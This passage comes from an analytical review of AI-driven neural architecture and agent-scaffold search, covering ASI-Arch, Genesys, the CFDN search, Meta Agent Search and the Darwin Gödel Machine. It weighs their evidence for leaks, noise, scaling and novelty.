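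The next revision updated the matrix before the vector. Perplexity improved, but performance on common sense and retrieval got worse. An agent whose profile covered predictive representations (which parts of the past are useful for predicting the future) took this as a sign that the wrong memory was correcting the error first. It reversed the order, which produced CFDN in round 68.

The separate test scores in the prompt let the agent work out what had gone wrong, which it could not have done if told only that the design had failed. But trying the opposite order is a fairly obvious next step after one order gives mixed results, and the agent may not have needed those particular scores to think of it. The apparent improvement in retrieval came from the easier test, so the agents' explanation of why the new order works could be wrong even though the design has lower perplexity.

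### Removing parts of the team

Liu and colleagues removed features of the team one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the agents had no disciplinary profiles. In another, they lost their private notes and conversations after each round. In a third, they took turns in a fixed order. All versions had 80 rounds and kept the shared record of results.

| Version | Best utility | Designs tested | Designs that beat the earlier design they were based on |
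|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| No profiles | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Fixed turns | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three features help. Their results are consistent with that, but they report only one run of each version. Two of the versions reused the full team's first 16 rounds, which makes the comparison less dependent on luck, but the searches could still diverge by chance in the remaining 64 rounds.

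A run's best utility depends on a single design. For the full team, that design was CFDN, whose retrieval score was misleading. The last column uses many more designs, and on it the full team did worse than both the version without profiles and the version with fixed turns. That measure is not decisive either, because a poor design is easier to improve on than a good one. Only the version without private memory did badly on both measures, so the evidence for private memory is somewhat stronger than for the other two features.

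Noise could also explain much of the difference in best utility. Liu and colleagues based the scales in the utility formula on how much the scores varied in preliminary experiments. If that was variation between repeated runs of the same design, and the three scores varied independently, the utility of a single design would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. The gaps between the full team and the other versions are smaller, at 0.28 to 0.50.

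The timing of the best designs is also weak evidence. The search without profiles found its best design in round 22 and made no further progress, which Liu and colleagues interpret as getting stuck. But if all 80 rounds had been independent and equally likely to produce the best design, it would have come by round 22 about 28% of the time, and in round 68 or later, as it did for the full team, about 16% of the time. Because every version kept the shared results, the experiment does not show how much the team gained from seeing them, or how well GPT-6 Astra would have done with 80 independent requests.

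## Whether the reported gains are real and survive at larger scale

A design can win a search without being better than the baseline. Its code may give it access to the tokens it has to predict, it may use more computation, or the baseline may have poor training settings. The search may also have favored designs that suit particular benchmarks, or the winning score may be due to chance. Chance is the hardest to rule out because that requires repeated training runs, which take a lot of computation. Even a real gain in a small model may shrink or disappear in a larger one.

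### Code that sees future tokens

During training, a language model processes every position in a text at once. At each position it predicts the next token, so the code must hide that token and everything after it. If the code hides them incompletely, the model can use what it sees of them to make its prediction. Its loss then falls, but the advantage disappears when the model writes text, because the later tokens don't exist yet. The mistake can be as subtle as a layer that subtracts the average vector of the whole text from each position, which passes a little information from the end of the text to the beginning.

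In Genesys, Cheng and colleagues test every design directly for leaks from later tokens by changing those tokens. Xu and colleagues describe a similar test in ASI-Arch, but only for the models with 340 million parameters. In the first stage, they relied on code checks, a language model's review and a rule that discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. DeltaNet's loss in that stage was 4.57, so the rule applied only below about 4.12. A design whose loss fell to 4.2 because of a leak would have passed this rule and looked better than all 105 final designs, the best of which reached 4.31. The later test should have kept such designs out of the final list, but they could still have served as parents for other designs.

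Liu and colleagues describe reviewing the mathematics and checking that the code matches it, but they report no test that changes later tokens to see whether earlier predictions change, which would reveal a leak. One of their results resembles the effect of a leak. On the simplest retrieval task with 4,000-token texts, the small version of Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN) nearly always continued the answer when given the correct text so far, but almost never wrote it unaided. A leak is still unlikely, because the same model wrote the answer unaided 89% of the time with 1,000-token texts. CFDN's perplexity was also only about 3% lower than the baseline's, its score hardly changed on the task with several competing facts, and its published equations use only current and earlier tokens. But the training code processes tokens in chunks, which is more complicated than the equations, and a direct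 test would have settled the question with little effort.

### Extra computation and weak baselines

Liu and colleagues gave each design the same training budget of 1.56 × 10¹⁹ operations and divided it by the operations the design uses per token to set the number of training tokens. Gated DeltaNet uses 1.04 billion operations per token, so it trained on 15.0 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses 1.15 billion and trained on 13.5 billion tokens. CFDN uses 0.01% more operations per token than Gated DeltaNet-2, which shortened its training by one step out of 6,453.

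ASI-Arch's finalists all trained on the same number of tokens, however long that took. In Xu and colleagues' speed test, the five finalists trained at 68% to 82% of DeltaNet's speed and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the slowest finalist takes to train, DeltaNet could train on 48% more text.

The baseline's training settings also affect the comparison. Researchers usually train every design with the same settings, as Liu and colleagues did, but this can be unfair to a new design that needs different ones. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested this for the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Its loss with the standard settings was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for an ordinary transformer, so they tried 25 other configurations. According to Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in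 *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 23 of the 25 still underperformed.

A well-designed baseline also leaves less to gain, because improvements overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much several historical changes reduce computation, starting from an LSTM. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but applying the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9. A component that improves DeltaNet may therefore add little to a newer design that already solves the same problem differently.

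### Benchmarks that guided the search

A search that keeps the designs with the best scores on certain benchmarks will partly select for quirks of those benchmarks. Testing the winners on new benchmarks can reveal this. ASI-Arch's five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the eight benchmarks that guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones.

The smaller gain on the new benchmarks doesn't show that the search overfitted, because Mamba2 shows the same pattern, and people designed it without any influence from the search. Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the first eight benchmarks and lost by 0.13 on the six new ones. The new benchmarks may be less sensitive to this kind of improvement. The smaller gain is still the safer estimate of what a user would see on a new task.

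CFDN's 0.9-point lead on real documents was also measured on tests that its search never used, so its advantage extended beyond the tests that guided the search.

### The luckiest of 1,773 designs

Two training runs of the same design end with different scores because they start from different random weights and may process the training text in a different order. A search that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep one raised by chance.

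Suppose all 1,773 designs in ASI-Arch were exactly as good as the baseline, and each score contained normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a figure chosen for illustration. The highest of 1,773 scores would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The top design would therefore appear about 3.4 × 0.5 = 1.7 points better than the baseline, even though its true advantage is zero.

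Now suppose that some designs really are better and others worse, with true differences that have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around the baseline. The best estimate for any one design is then:

Expected true gain = observed gain × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²)

The expected true gain is 0.26 times the observed gain, so for an observed gain of 1.5 points, we should expect about 0.4 points to be real and the other 1.1 to be luck. The design still has about a 94% chance of being better than the baseline.

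Retraining the finalists with new random seeds corrects this, as long as the researchers ignore the original scores. Luck in the second run didn't affect which design they chose, so the new score will average about 0.4 points above the baseline instead of 1.5. A single new run is still noisy, as is the baseline's score. Measuring a gain of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 13 runs each of the design and the baseline. That may be feasible for a few finalists, but not for every candidate.

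Choosing the finalist with the highest score after retraining reintroduces some of the luck that retraining removed. If five equally good finalists each get one new run, the highest score will be about 0.6 points above their average.

### How much of the finalists' lead could be luck

To measure the noise at a realistic size, Zhao and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter transformer three times, on 23 billion tokens each time. Its average scores on 12 benchmarks were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the noise will differ with other benchmarks and training lengths. But it suggests that the best result from Genesys, Geogate's 0.03-point lead over a GPT, is indistinguishable from noise.

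ASI-Arch's results are stronger because its five finalists were retrained at 1.3 billion parameters. The luck that helped them stand out among 1,773 tiny networks should not affect their new scores, and averaging all five avoids selecting the luckiest. Their average is 51.60%, 0.56 points above DeltaNet and 0.22 above Mamba2. If the noise is similar to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, each gap has a standard error of about 0.23 points. In that case, the finalists as a group are probably better than DeltaNet but may be no better than Mamba2.

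CFDN was the only discovered design that Liu and colleagues reported at 1.3 billion parameters, so its result at that size was not chosen from several winners. But its lead on planted facts in the full evaluation fell from 4 points in the small model to 0.4 in the larger one. The drop could be due to luck, model size or both.

### The same designs at two sizes

Xu and colleagues published results at both 20 million and 340 million parameters for 100 of their 105 final designs. HyenaMAFR had the largest benchmark gain over Gated DeltaNet at the smaller size, 4.09 points, but gained 1.28 points at the larger size, slightly below the average of 1.35. The best design at the larger size, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, gained 2.48 points there and 0.43 at the smaller size.

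Across all 100 designs, the correlation between the two benchmark gains is roughly zero, so the small benchmark scores did not help identify the best designs among those that passed the search's filters. All 100 had already passed those filters, which tends to weaken any correlation, but the small benchmarks were also very noisy. Each used 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for a single score and about 0.8 points for an average of seven scores. Some of that error cancels if every design answers the same questions.

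Training loss was more useful, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sizes. Every design still had a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet at the larger size, but the average advantage shrank from 3.6% to 1.4%. Some of that drop is expected because the search favored designs with low losses. The rest suggests that the extra gates and filters help tiny networks more than larger ones.

### Transformer changes that failed to carry over

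Human designs have the same problem. By 2021, researchers had published many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a transformer of 223 million parameters. They also trained each version five times for an eighth of the full run to measure how much results varied by chance.

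Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mainly small changes (such as a different activation function), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the same codebase the team used. Coding errors are unlikely to explain the poor results, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had found in 2019, was among the designs that did poorly.

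Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures at several sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one can change with scale. A search that ranks designs at one small size could therefore pick one that isn't the best at larger sizes, even if its measurements had no noise.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters. Making 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false positive, so they required stronger evidence. Only two passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization steps, gained 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts.

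Seven promising changes, including Softpick, trained successfully at 3 billion parameters and beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are overstated. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and a combination that had not clearly beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters coming first.

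One of the seven was the squared activation function that So and colleagues found in 2021 through an automated search that did not use a language model. It gained 0.5 points at the smaller size, too little to pass the stricter threshold, and 0.9 at the larger one. The test was demanding because the baseline already used a better activation function than the one So and colleagues had replaced. It is also a rare case of a different group testing part of a design from an automated search.

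Some failures would not have been clear from the loss alone. Two changes to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% and 3.0% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 and 6 points. A search that ranks designs only by loss could treat such a design as nearly successful and keep building on it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small tests can also reject good designs. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much less computation one design needs than another to reach the same loss, and whether that factor changes with scale. For most of the changes they tested, the factor was below two and stayed about the same, but for the move from LSTMs to transformers it grew with scale. A transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The researchers extrapolate a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. Their models had only 1.6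 million to 29 million parameters, so the larger factors are uncertain.

Suppose a new design is only 0.9 times as efficient as a transformer at the size used in a search, but this factor is multiplied by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in computation. After four such increases, the design would be about 4.6 times as efficient as a transformer, but the search would have discarded it at the start. A loop that relies on tiny networks is therefore best suited to finding small improvements that do not depend on scale, and may miss a design as important as the transformer.

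Zhao and colleagues tested hyper-connections and attention residuals, two methods that change how information passes between layers. Both did much worse than the baseline, although their inventors had reported gains in far larger models. The difference in scale may explain this, but Zhao and colleagues also left out part of the original hyper-connections method, which may also have contributed to its poor result.

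### How far the tests are from frontier training

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token. By that estimate, the largest runs used about 1 × 10²⁰ operations in Genesys and ASI-Arch and 7 × 10²⁰ in CFDN. Meta's AIRA project used models with up to 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 50,000 times as many as CFDN and more than 300,000 times as many as ASI-Arch's finalists.

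ASI-Arch increased scale about a thousandfold between its first tests and its finalists, and the loss advantage had already shrunk by more than half over that range. These results are therefore very weak evidence about whether the same designs would improve a frontier model, where any gain could be larger, smaller or negative.

The published figures for all three searches come from the teams that ran them, including those from ASI-Arch's two repeat runs, which repeated the search but did not retrain the five finalists. The code for Genesys and ASI-Arch is public, so another group could retrain their best designs. A few runs of FusionGatedFIRNet, CFDN and well-tuned baselines, with new seeds and equal computation, would test these gains better than another thousand small candidates would.

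| Check | Genesys | ASI-Arch | CFDN search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future tokens | Direct test before training | Direct test at 340 million parameters; loss limit and code review before that | Review of the mathematics and code |
| Computation | Rejects designs that take over 5 times as long as a GPT | Same number of tokens; stops designs over 2 times slower than the baseline | Same training computation; at most 1.2 times the baseline's time per step |
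| Human designs in the final comparison | GPT, Mamba2, RWKV7, RetNet, TTT | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, Gated DeltaNet-2 |
| Final benchmarks | Nine that are informative for small models | Eight from the search and six new ones | Full versions of the search's tests and six new retrieval tests |
| Designs in the largest test | Five | Five | One |
| Repetition | One published score per design | One published score per design; two shorter repeat searches | One seed per design |
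| Largest test | 350 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 87 billion tokens |

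## How new the designs are and what people supplied

Most of the designs from these searches are new arrangements of parts that people had already invented. Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN) goes slightly further by changing the learning rule of a linear-attention memory. None of the searches has produced a new family of architectures, partly because language models tend to return to familiar ideas and partly because people gave them narrow tasks and usually decided which part of the network could change.

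### Five degrees of novelty

A "new architecture" can be anything from a transformer with wider layers to a system that works on different principles. The table lists five degrees of novelty, each with an example from human research and the machine-made designs that fit it.

| Degree of novelty | Human example | Designs from the searches |
|---|---|---|
| New setting | A wider feed-forward layer | Most edits by Sheng and Padmanabhan's self-programming model |
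| New arrangement of known parts | The Sandwich Transformer, which reorders a transformer's layers | ASI-Arch's finalists, Genesys's Geogate, the reordered models from Meta's AIRA project |
| New mechanism within a family | DeltaNet, which corrects its memory before writing to it | CFDN |
| New family | Linear attention, the transformer | None |
| New kind of general-purpose system | The language model, which took over many tasks that once needed separate programs | None |

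All five ASI-Arch finalists send information along several paths and combine the results with learned gates. PathGateFusionNet, for example, first sets how much of its input to copy straight through, then divides the rest among a short-range path, a longer-range path and DeltaNet's memory. Xu and colleagues used a language model to list the components in all 1,773 designs. The best 105 relied mainly on gates and convolutions, both long established, and rarely used exotic components such as mechanisms from physics.

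CFDN is harder to classify. Its extra vector builds on a human design, Parallax, so the main contribution from the agents run by Liu and colleagues was to update that vector before the memory matrix. This changes what the memory learns from each token, so it counts as a small new mechanism, though a stricter judge could call it a new arrangement.

### Where ASI-Arch's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace each component of each design to the notes on published papers, the lessons from earlier experiments, or the designing model's own invention.

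| Designs | Published papers | Earlier experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The best 105 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| The other designs | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

Original components were more than a third less common in the best designs than in the others. Xu and colleagues say this is desirable in such a specialized field, and it is if the goal is a higher score. But the search may have put original ideas at a disadvantage, because it trained every candidate briefly and with the same settings, which favors changes that work immediately. A new mechanism may need different settings or several rounds of repair before it beats a well-known one.

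The percentages are only a rough guide because the categories overlap. A lesson from an earlier experiment may concern an idea that first came from a paper, and an idea that looks original may come from the model's training data. In both cases, the percentages would understate the share from published papers.

Language models are also unreliable judges of originality. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested leading models on 1,381 research ideas and found that their reasoning resembled that of experts, but their verdicts often differed. Sorting components by source is a different task from rating novelty, but the 10.1% figure is probably closer to an upper limit than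 to a good estimate.

### When random choices beat the model's

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* describes software that Sony researchers built to try to keep language models from repeating patterns in their training data. The software collected 1,422 reusable modules from four public code libraries and represents each network as a tree of modules and settings. At each step, an algorithm picks a type of change, such as swapping one module for another or repeating a change that worked before, and then picks a prompt. Some prompts leave most of the decision to the language model, some push it away from its usual choices, and some leave it only the details.

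The search started from a small image classifier that reached 24.2% accuracy after one epoch of training on photographs of 100 kinds of object. When the language model (Qwen3-8B) rewrote the network's code directly, the best of 100 designs reached 28.6%. The full method reached 40.8%. With 100 epochs of training per design, direct rewriting reached 75.0% and the full method reached 81.7%.

One experiment isolated the model's judgment by allowing only module swaps. Accuracy reached 30.0% when Qwen chose where to make the swap and picked the new module from eight random candidates, and 35.6% when software chose both at random. Over 100 attempts, then, Qwen's knowledge of good designs led to worse results than random choice. The researchers note that prior knowledge should help more when there are fewer attempts.

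It is unclear whether this applies to stronger models. The full method did about equally well with the 4-billion-, 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, but all three are much weaker than leading companies' current models. The searches were also noisy, so a gap of a few points may mean little. Liu and colleagues had the same worry about GPT-6 Astra, so they gave their agents different scientific backgrounds.

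The Sony method makes the arrangements of modules more varied, but every module in its library came from code that people had written. Its designs are therefore new arrangements of existing modules.

### How experts rate model-written ideas

Experts can also judge originality by rating ideas without knowing who wrote them. Studies that use this method cover AI research broadly, not architectures in particular, but they test the same ability to propose something new.

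In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The 79 researchers who reviewed both sets gave the model's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.84.

The procedure favored the model because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, it could generate many ideas and select from them, while each person contributed only one. Claude wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, though only about 200 were distinct. Of the 49 people, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

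In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. New reviewers then rated the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
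| Novelty, model ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness, model ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with so few projects, that lead could be due to chance. The drop in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Perhaps the first reviewers were too generous to the model's proposals, or perhaps a finished paper made the familiar parts easier to recognize.

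In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the source. The experts found that 12 of 50 documents (24%) either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed a large part of their method without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. The figure was 36% when cases where those authors could not be reached were included. Two of the 12 were among the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published in 2024. All 50 documents came from language models, so the study does not show how much borrowing the same experts would have found in human proposals.

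The models in these studies are now old, but a larger study of newer models is no more favorable. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published through 2025, then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. On a measure of shared problems, approaches and research plans, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

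Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no human paper might be good ideas that everyone else missed. They asked experts to rate proposals and papers without telling them the source of each. The proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a published paper has usually survived months of experiments and revision, while a proposal is a first draft. Most of the models were also small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

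An architecture search can cope with many bad ideas because it tests them and discards the failures. Copying is a bigger problem because a copy of a good published design will train just as well as an original one. ASI-Arch's novelty check compares each proposal's explanation with those of the five most similar proposals from the same search, so it could easily miss a copy of a published design. Liu and colleagues use a reviewer agent to compare proposals with published work, which is better but still fallible. A similar automated check in the system that Gupta and Pruthi tested removed only about 1% of proposals and passed the ones that experts later identified as direct copies.

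### Do people do anything different?

One reply is that human architectures also recombine known parts. Attention, feed-forward layers, residual connections and layer normalization existed before the transformer. DeltaNet applies a learning rule from 1960 to linear attention, and Gated DeltaNet adds a form of forgetting that other models already used. FusionGatedFIRNet, ASI-Arch's best design, is a similar step. If such a design counts as new when a person publishes it, the same standard should apply to a machine's design.

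There is some evidence, though, that people recombine less than models do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave summaries of those works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human papers, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the generated ideas, depending on the model. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, because asking models to look for gaps across several papers encourages ideas that connect those papers.

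The reply is convincing for the second degree of novelty and partly for the third. It doesn't show that models can produce a new family, which people have done several times. But the searches so far are weak evidence that models can't, because new families are rare among human designs too. If we assume for illustration that one in 10,000 designs starts a new family, the roughly 3,000 designs from Genesys, ASI-Arch and the CFDN search had only a 26% chance of including one.

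The real chance was lower because most of those designs could not have been that different. ASI-Arch and the CFDN search could change only the attention layer. Genesys could redesign the whole block, but it was set to start from scratch for only 5% of designs, or about 58 of 1,162.

### What people supplied

*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, a system that designs small image classifiers without a starting design. People describe a general research direction, and the language model writes the first networks itself. On CIFAR-10, the search went from a first network with 18.91% accuracy to one with 94.11%.

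| Input | Genesys | ASI-Arch | CFDN search | HypoExplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A better block for language models | A better linear-attention layer | A better linear-attention layer | A small image classifier that follows a general research direction |
| Starting point | Five human designs | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet-2 | No existing design |
| Allowed changes | Any part of the block | The attention layer, except its inputs and outputs | How the layer stores, updates and reads its memory | The whole network and its training settings |
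| Literature | 297 papers, plus web and academic search | About 150 notes on roughly 100 papers | Profiles of 16 fields, plus published work | No library of papers |
| Score | Average of 29 benchmarks | Loss, benchmarks and a language model's rating | Language modeling, common sense and retrieval | Accuracy, with some weight on training time |
| Budget | About 1,000 trained designs | 1,773 experiments; about 20,000 GPU hours including later tests | 80 rounds | A time limit for each training run |
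| Final selection | The five best designs went on to the largest size | Researchers chose about 150 designs, then five | The design with the highest score | The most accurate design |

The model chose none of the goals or scores in the table, and these strongly influenced the results. CFDN won largely because of its retrieval score, and a search without that score picked a different design. The list of allowed parts can matter as much. In Meta's AIRA project, the largest gain at 1 billion parameters came from a design with Mamba layers, which people had added to the options.

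People also put expertise into the instructions. ASI-Arch's prompt, for example, tells the model to process text in chunks, write code that works with any batch size, and keep the network's width and number of attention heads unchanged. Someone who knew linear attention well had to write those rules. They prevent many useless experiments and also keep every design close to DeltaNet.

Supplying the literature is the task in which a model has most clearly replaced people. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, with a tool for searching the web and writing reports, to find and summarize papers on linear attention and architecture design. They converted its report into the same format as the library people had compiled, then ran the search again for 120 results.

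| Library | Best score | Area under the best-score curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people, first run | 2.516 | 281.3 |
| Chosen by people, second run | 2.431 | 280.1 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.5 | 2.550 | 285.6 |

The area is larger when a search finds good designs early. GPT-5.5's library did best on both measures, but its best score beat the first run's by 0.034, less than the 0.085 difference between the two runs that shared a library. One run is enough to show that a model can do this job adequately, but not that it does it better. People still chose the topic and the format, and the papers were human research.

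A search may not need a library of papers, since Genesys made most of its usual progress without one. But the models had already learned about many published architectures in training, so removing the library does not remove human knowledge from the search.

### What every search kept fixed

All of these searches trained their networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Those that designed language models also kept next-token prediction as the main training task, used text that people had selected, and built the models from a stack of repeated blocks. ASI-Arch and the CFDN search used the same optimizer settings for every candidate. They also rejected or stopped designs that trained too slowly, which favors operations that run well on current chips.

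These choices make the experiments comparable, but they rule out the highest degree of novelty. A network that learned by some other method would fail the short training test that every Genesys design has to pass, and perplexity is undefined for a system that doesn't assign probabilities to tokens. To look for a new kind of general-purpose system, people would have to let the search change the learning method and the training task as well. They would also have to replace next-token loss with a score that can compare very different systems fairly while they are still small.

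## Language models that design software around an existing model

A language model can also redesign an AI system by rewriting its scaffold, the software around the model, without changing the network itself. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% of the tasks with one scaffold and 81.8% with another, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the higher figure from the public code. A gain of that size might satisfy someone who wanted a better AI system, even though it involves no new architecture.

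### Why scaffolds are easier to search

Software tests a new scaffold by running an existing model with it on a set of tasks and counting the successes. A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours, while testing a single new block requires training a network, which takes hours even for a tiny one. Scaffold tests also use the full-size model, so nobody has to guess whether a result from a tiny network will hold for a large one.

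Failures are also easier to diagnose, because an agent leaves a readable record of every command and reply, while a failed training run leaves little more than a loss curve and some scores. Lee and colleagues measured how much these records help when Claude Opus 4.6 writes scaffolds for a text classifier. The table gives the scaffolds' accuracy in percent on the tasks used for the search.

| What Claude could see | Median scaffold | Best scaffold |
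|---|---|---|
| Only the starting scaffold (independent attempts) | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Earlier code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Earlier code, scores and full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The independent attempts were allowed the same number of tests as the full system, a control that most of the network searches lacked. The loop did much better than the independent attempts, but only when Claude could read the full records. When Claude could see only the scores, the loop did no better than they did.

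### Meta Agent Search

Much of this work builds on *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). In its method, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 writes Python code for agents that use the weaker GPT-3.5. People supply an archive of known designs and fewer than 100 lines of basic functions, such as one for querying the model. In each round, GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code and twice reviews its proposal for novelty. Software tests the agent on sample questions, and GPT-4 gets up to five chances to fix errors. The agent and its score then go into the archive for the next round.

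After 30 rounds in each subject, the best agents scored as follows on separate test questions. Reading is measured by F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Subject | Best of seven human designs | Automatic prompt tuning | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
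| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but the other two are about the size of the margins of error. Hu and colleagues optimized only for the score, not for the cost of running the agent.

The designs combined familiar steps in elaborate ways. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent drafted several answers, collected criticism from simulated experts, revised the drafts and combined the best ones. GPT-4 had introduced parts of this design in rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12, so the archive helped it build on earlier work.

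Hu and colleagues then tested the mathematics agents on other tasks without further search. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best agent scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best human design. The agents beat the human designs by about five to six points on reading comprehension but had no clear advantage on mixed subjects (62.4% to 67.0%, against 65.9%).

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

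In Meta Agent Search, the agent that writes the designs never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by having a coding agent rewrite its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

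The agent may rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow. It may not change the language model's weights, the tests, or the software that decides which agents to keep and develop further. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
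2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

Because any agent can become a parent, the archive grows into a tree with many branches. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed that agent.

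The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agent could view selected lines of a file, replace a specific piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the agents used o3-mini to solve the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark, which is the better estimate of the gain.

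Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agent that makes the changes stays the same, so there is no self-improvement. This version still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks, so most of the progress came from ordinary repeated search. Without an archive there was almost no progress, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on that benchmark are unlikely to be due to luck. None of the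 versions made 80 independent changes to the starting agent, so the experiment does not compare the loop with repeated single requests.

### Improving the method of improvement

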